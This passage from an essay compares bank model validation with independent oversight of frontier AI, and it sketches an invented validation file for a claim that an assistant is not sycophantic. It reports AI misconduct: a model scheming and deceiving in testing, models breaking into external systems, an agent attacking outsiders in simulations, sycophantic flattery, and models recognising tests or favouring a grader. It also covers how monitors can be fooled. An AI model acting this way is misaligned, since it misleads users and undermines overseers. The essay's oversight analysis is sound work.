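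Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard method and €50 billion under its own models. The bank has to use €72.5 billion, which is 72.5% of the standard figure, so at 8% it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion. Lowering its own estimates further would not reduce this requirement.

The committee also set minimum values for some of the estimates themselves, but these have much less effect. It raised the lowest chance of default a bank may use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. Even the safest group of German loans had a default rate about ten times the new minimum, so that minimum would have left most of the gap.

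The main attraction of a floor is that it works without anyone knowing whether a bank's estimates are biased or merely mistaken. Its weakness is that it overrides good estimates as well as bad ones. A bank whose models accurately give €50 billion and one whose models should have given €70 billion both have to use €72.5 billion. A bank whose own estimate is below the floor can also replace safe loans with riskier ones in the same standard category, earning more interest without needing extra capital. Regulators had let banks use their own models partly to end that practice.

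In the European Union, the floor took effect in January 2025 at 50% of the standard total. It is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use a lower standard figure for companies that have no public credit rating and whose chance of default is 0.5% or less according to the bank's own model. Part of the floor therefore depends on the estimates the floor is supposed to limit. The concession also covers the borrowers for whom Behn and colleagues found the largest proportional errors.

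Britain plans to start its floor in January 2027. In February 2025 Canada's regulator indefinitely postponed further increases in its floor, which was then 67.5%. The United States has for years had a stricter rule, which requires its largest banks to meet their capital requirements under both the standard method and their own models. In 2023 US regulators proposed to stop using banks' own credit models to set capital, but they did not adopt the proposal in that form.

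A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favours simpler rules backed by strong capital requirements. One example is the *leverage ratio*, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores how risky they are. A bank can't improve this ratio by changing a risk model, though it can take more risk without lowering the ratio. The review also notes that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks, which makes international agreement harder.

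## What independent challenge of a frontier model would require

Regulators can set a minimum for a bank's risk estimates because they have a standard measure of risk. Nobody has a standard measure of what an AI system is pursuing, so the public depends more on people who can challenge the developer's account. The conditions that testers have to meet in banking apply to frontier AI almost unchanged, but only some of banking's methods for testing a model's claimed purpose do.

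### Which methods carry over

A validator who assesses the conceptual soundness of a model that predicts corporate defaults knows roughly what to expect. Falling sales should raise a firm's estimated chance of default, and if the model lowers it instead, the model is probably wrong. Validators have no comparable theory for predicting which objective a network will learn from a given reward. Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' preferences from the training history, but those agents only had to choose between coloured shapes.

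In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, adapt the 2011 bank guidance to language models. They propose that validators review the research on the underlying model, check the data used to customise it, question the choice of prompts and settings, and compare the result with alternatives. They say it is "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the underlying model's training data. Their checks could establish whether a model summarises customers' complaints accurately, but not what it learned to pursue.

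Validators can still examine the reward as they would any other proxy. They can give the reward model pairs of answers and see which it scores higher. If it scores a convincing wrong answer above a clumsy right one, training will favour convincing answers, and the developer can find this out before training starts. A correct reward doesn't guarantee that the system will learn the intended objective, though. In CoinRun, the agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin but still learned to run to the right.

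Outcomes analysis loses the most in the move from banking to AI. A bank gets only about 250 trading results a year, but each is a definite profit or loss. An AI developer can collect millions of conversations with no such measure of how well each one served the user, so someone has to judge, and a confident wrong answer that fooled the user may fool the judge too.

Developers can partly make up for this with more tests. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n independent tests without a failure:

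$$\text{highest plausible failure rate} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model passes twelve independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. Variants of one scenario don't count as independent tests, so a developer that generates 3,000 prompts from twelve templates may have little more evidence than twelve tests would provide.

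#### Monitoring and benchmarking

Ongoing monitoring carries over better from banks to AI developers. *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that the banks' methods assume a model stays the same between reviews, whereas some AI systems can change materially without anyone formally redeveloping them. Sharma would therefore add continuous monitoring to periodic validation. Developers are well placed to do this for models they run on their own servers, because they can record every action.

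According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used a new long-running model saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

Developers can spoil a monitor's evidence by training the model against every failure the monitor catches. The model may then stop failing, or it may only stop failing in ways the monitor can see. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes an analysis of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

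Monitoring also can't undo irreversible harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that detection can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The paper is preliminary, and the two Federal Reserve staff members wrote it in their own names. Their proof depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers can't intercept the harmful action, but a developer can let them do so by making an agent wait for approval before it deletes or sends anything.

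Nagaraj and Lee also argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. A bank can cover a bad loan from its capital, but money can't undo every harm an agent could cause. Instead of requiring capital, they would limit what agents can do. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much the agent can reach. Suppose that in one task out of 10,000, an agent wrongly deletes every record it can reach, and each lost record costs $50. With access to 20,000 records, the expected loss is $100 per task. With access to 200, it is $1. Like the output floor for banks, this limit works even if nobody knows what the agent is pursuing.

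Benchmarking is most useful when it reveals a difference between models. Mythos 5's record in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises looked even worse because several other models hardly ever attacked outsiders. A developer can also run its old and new models on the same requests, which JPMorgan Chase's reviewers failed to do. Agreement between models is less reassuring because developers train them on similar text with similar kinds of reward, so they may share a fault.

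### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Bank validators work for the bank, and the 2011 guidance tried to protect them through separate reporting lines and pay. Most outside testers of frontier models depend on the developer for permission instead.

The nonprofit METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement in June 2026. METR (2026) told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. This disclosure helps, but readers still can't know what METR would have written without that requirement.

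The terms had improved by November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced reviews by METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In an *embedded* assessment, the evaluators work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit takes no fee and controls what its report says. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant extra access, and can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

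Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction matters because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before releasing it.

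*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

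Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator who hopes for deeper access later still has a reason to be tactful. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Governments can remove that pressure by paying evaluators and guaranteeing their access. The UK AI Security Institute meets the first condition because it is publicly funded. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, but they choose the evaluators themselves. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody suitable. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor of their choice every year to check that they comply with the law.

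Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose a separate body that would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals.

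### Expertise and access

An outsider with the right skills can find problems a developer has missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company did not know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

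Poor access limited an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which spent six days at OpenAI in July and August examining how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A lack of details about training similarly limited the UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos 5.

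Most people who understand how a particular frontier model was trained work for the company that trained it. A bank's validators can learn the mathematics of a loan-default model from textbooks, but no textbook describes the reward signals used to train GPT-6 Astra. Outside experts therefore need access to gain the necessary expertise, as well as to carry out the review.

OpenAI's new reviews offer more access than before. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, using versions of the model saved during training and samples of what it wrote. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, compared with three person-weeks for METR's review of Anthropic.

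Apollo's plan is unusually close to bank validation because it starts with claims that could turn out to be false. Two of them are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Apollo will test these claims against training data, saved versions of the models and monitoring records. Apollo is looking for one kind of unwanted objective, but investigators could use the same approach to find others.

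Critics say OpenAI still falls short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the reviews but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from that promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should see what employees doing the same kind of work can see, and that a developer should explain why it refuses a request. A safety researcher at the company could then say whether the evaluators were missing anything important.

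### Who can delay a release

Developers have stopped their own work several times. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The document also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

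These controls are useful, but OpenAI decides when to use them. It also decides when to carry out its plans for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case sets out the developer's reasoning so that critics can challenge specific claims, but someone independent still has to challenge them and have the authority to reject the case.

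Outsiders have influenced models at least twice. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version. But Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 system card that Apollo's findings largely matched its own, so it might have fixed the problem without Apollo. The same year, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

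The security flaws were probably easier to act on because anyone at OpenAI could reproduce the attack. An evaluator who suspects an unwanted objective usually has a pattern of behaviour that fits more than one explanation, and the developer may prefer the innocent one. Such evidence has little effect unless someone can require a delay while investigators gather more. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded reviews may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

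Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI has said can delay a launch. This gives an evaluator a route to someone with authority, which JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers effectively lacked. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls the company, and Transluce can't delay a launch itself.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply mainly to models already on the market. The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the company decides when to launch and the Commission must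 justify any intervention afterwards.

### Proposals that would change this

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit internally, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

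A compulsory wait would give evaluators time before the developer commits itself, but the proposed periods look short. Apollo's review at OpenAI will take four months, and even METR's review of one part of Anthropic's monitoring took longer than 14 days. Evaluators could finish in 90 days only if they had access, staff and tools in place when the wait began.

A law that lets the government block a model also has to specify how strong the evidence must be. If officials had to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent, they could not block a model for political reasons or on a hunch. But evidence about a learned objective would rarely meet that standard. UK AISI's experiments with Mythos 5, for example, produced good evidence of a dangerous tendency but none of an imminent catastrophe. A regulator could use a lower standard for a short delay than for a ban, so that an evaluator's documented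 concern might justify 30 days of further testing, while a ban would still need a judge.

Charnock and colleagues want reviews to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, as the system matures, to the government if the company still failed to act. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, based on how far the auditors have to trust the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

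OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. If a public body did the testing, companies would no longer choose their own evaluators. The body would still need authority over the release, or developers could launch on schedule regardless of its findings.

### Objections to outside challenge

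Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy. Evaluators who work on site may see research plans, unreleased models or security arrangements unrelated to their review. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, supervising their work, limiting what they take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. On-site work can also be safer because the developer doesn't have to send sensitive material to another organisation.

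A company might also worry that evaluators will uncover something that damages its reputation or helps a plaintiff in court. Clear rules about publication and legal demands for documents would reduce that worry. Some of it has to remain, because an independent challenge must be able to produce findings that embarrass the company.

Reviews take up time that engineers could spend fixing problems. A developer can reduce that time by using standard contracts and having a staff member handle evaluators' requests. Banks found that validating every model every year left little time for the important ones. AI developers could avoid this by concentrating reviews on the claims that would do the most harm if they were false.

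Regulatory capture is harder to deal with. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives worsen the risks but asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Its rivals might reasonably suspect that it favours rules it can already meet. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

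A self-interested proposal can still be good, so it makes more sense to check its details than the motives behind it. Rules that require expensive paperwork from everyone favour large companies, and rules that let companies choose their evaluators or veto the findings favour all developers over the public. A law could reduce both problems by applying only to the most capable models and having a public body choose the evaluators. Developers could capture that body too, particularly if its staff expect to work for them later, which is why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in either direction.

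People who know banking have made some of the best arguments against the comparison with banks. Sharma doubts that tools built for stable models will work on systems that change between reviews. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital, the buffer that lets a bank tolerate an imperfect model. Nuclear power and aviation may be better comparisons, because operators there must show that a system is safe before they use it. But their safety cases rely on engineering theory about how parts fail, and OpenAI doubts that developers can make equally rigorous safety cases for AI models.

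Banking is useful for understanding how institutions fail, but it is a poor guide to how much testing is enough, because banks developed their methods for systems with clear outcomes and limited harms. At JPMorgan Chase, reviewers noticed problems with a new value-at-risk model, but traders wanted it and nobody made the bank fix it before use. The same could happen at an AI company, since the failure had little to do with the mathematics of value-at-risk.

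### A validation file for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its assistant serves users' interests rather than seeking their approval. The validation file described here, including its figures, is invented, but validators could assemble a real one with existing methods.

They would begin by rewriting the claim so that a test could refute it: "When the answer that best serves a user differs from the one the user would approve of, the assistant gives the second less than 1% of the time. Telling it what the user likes to hear does not change the substance of its answer." The file would also list the version of the assistant, the languages and the kinds of conversation that the claim covers.

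Someone then has to decide what users' interests are. For a medical question, validators could ask several doctors what a well-informed person in the user's position would want to know. The validators should exclude questions on which the doctors disagree and report how many they excluded. This narrows the claim but avoids presenting one expert's opinion as the user's interest.

#### Evidence from training

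The developer would list every reward signal, its weight, and any change since the previous version, and would supply the instructions it gave to raters. OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o arose after the company added a signal based on users' ratings, so a validator would look closely at any such signal.

The validators would then collect 400 pairs of answers in which specialists preferred one answer and ordinary users preferred the other. If the combined reward were higher for the users' choice in 260 pairs, it would favour user approval over specialist judgment 65% of the time. The developer should fix the reward before anyone tests the assistant.

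The developer could also train a small model twice, once with users' ratings and once without, to see what difference the ratings make. It could test versions of the assistant saved at several points in training. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. If later versions of the assistant win approval at users' expense more often, a good result for an early version is weak evidence about the final one.

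#### Situations that separate the two aims

| Situation | Answer that serves the user | Answer that wins approval |
|---|---|---|
| A user about to quit a job shares a business plan with a fatal flaw | Points out the flaw | Praises the plan |
| A user with chest pain wants to hear that it is stress | Urges immediate medical help | Offers reassurance |
| A user angrily disputes a correct answer | Explains it again | Gives in |
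| A user asks whether a program works, and one test has failed | Reports the failure | Says that it works |
| A user who admires harsh critics shares a good essay | Says that it is good | Invents faults |

The essay tests whether an assistant has learned to sound tough instead of being helpful. The validators would also include ordinary questions where a single answer serves both aims, because an assistant that disagreed with everyone could pass most of the tests in the table while being useless.

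#### Results that would refute the claim

The validators would decide on the number of situations in advance. If the developer could choose the number after seeing the results, it could keep adding situations until the assistant passed. To support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the validators would need 299 independent situations with no failures, or 473 with at most one.

They would then run 400 situations twice, changing only a note about the user in the background material. One version of the note says the user values frankness, and the other says the user gives high ratings to praise. Suppose the assistant gives the answer that serves the user 97% of the time with the first note and 89% with the second. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the result would refute the second part of the claim. An assistant that flatters out of habit would instead fail about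 equally often with both notes, which would refute the first part of the claim without suggesting that it seeks approval.

Some of the situations should come from real conversations, with personal details removed, because the assistant might recognise artificial ones as tests. If it serves users well only in the artificial situations, the claim does not hold in real use. The file would also include how often the assistant mentioned being tested.

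Judging 473 answers would take about 240 hours in total if two specialists each spent 15 minutes on every answer. That is little work for a company that trains frontier models.

#### Monitoring after release

Each week, specialists could judge a random sample of 500 real conversations in which interests and approval called for different responses. If the true failure rate is 1%, they should find about five failures. If the developer investigated whenever they found 11 or more, it would get a false alarm in about one week out of 75. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the developer would have an 89% chance of noticing in any given week.

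Those figures compare well with what a bank would get from back-testing its value-at-risk model, but the bank checks its model against actual trading losses, while these figures rest on specialists' opinions. The developer could check some of those opinions by asking users, with their consent, how things turned out a month later.

| Trigger | What has to happen | Who can end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
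| 11 or more failures in a weekly sample | Validators investigate within ten days | Lead validator |
| Users' ratings rise while specialists' scores fall | The developer stops changing the reward | Lead validator |
| The developer changes a reward signal or its weight | It stops making the claim until validators repeat the tests | Lead validator |
| New tests refute the claim | It withdraws the claim and delays the next release | Board's safety committee, with published reasons |
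| The assistant's flattery contributes to serious harm | It restores an earlier version | Regulator |

A rise in users' ratings should trigger an independent challenge because it would normally look like good news. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly because users in its trial seemed to like it.

The lead validator should not report to the people who launch products and should not receive a bonus tied to growth. A regulator or the board's safety committee could appoint the validator, and only the body that made the appointment should be able to approve a dismissal. The validator could delay a release for 30 days without anyone's permission, and the safety committee could shorten the delay only by publishing its reasons. The file would record every such override. At JPMorgan Chase, no one told senior managers that the bank was using models its reviewers had rejected.
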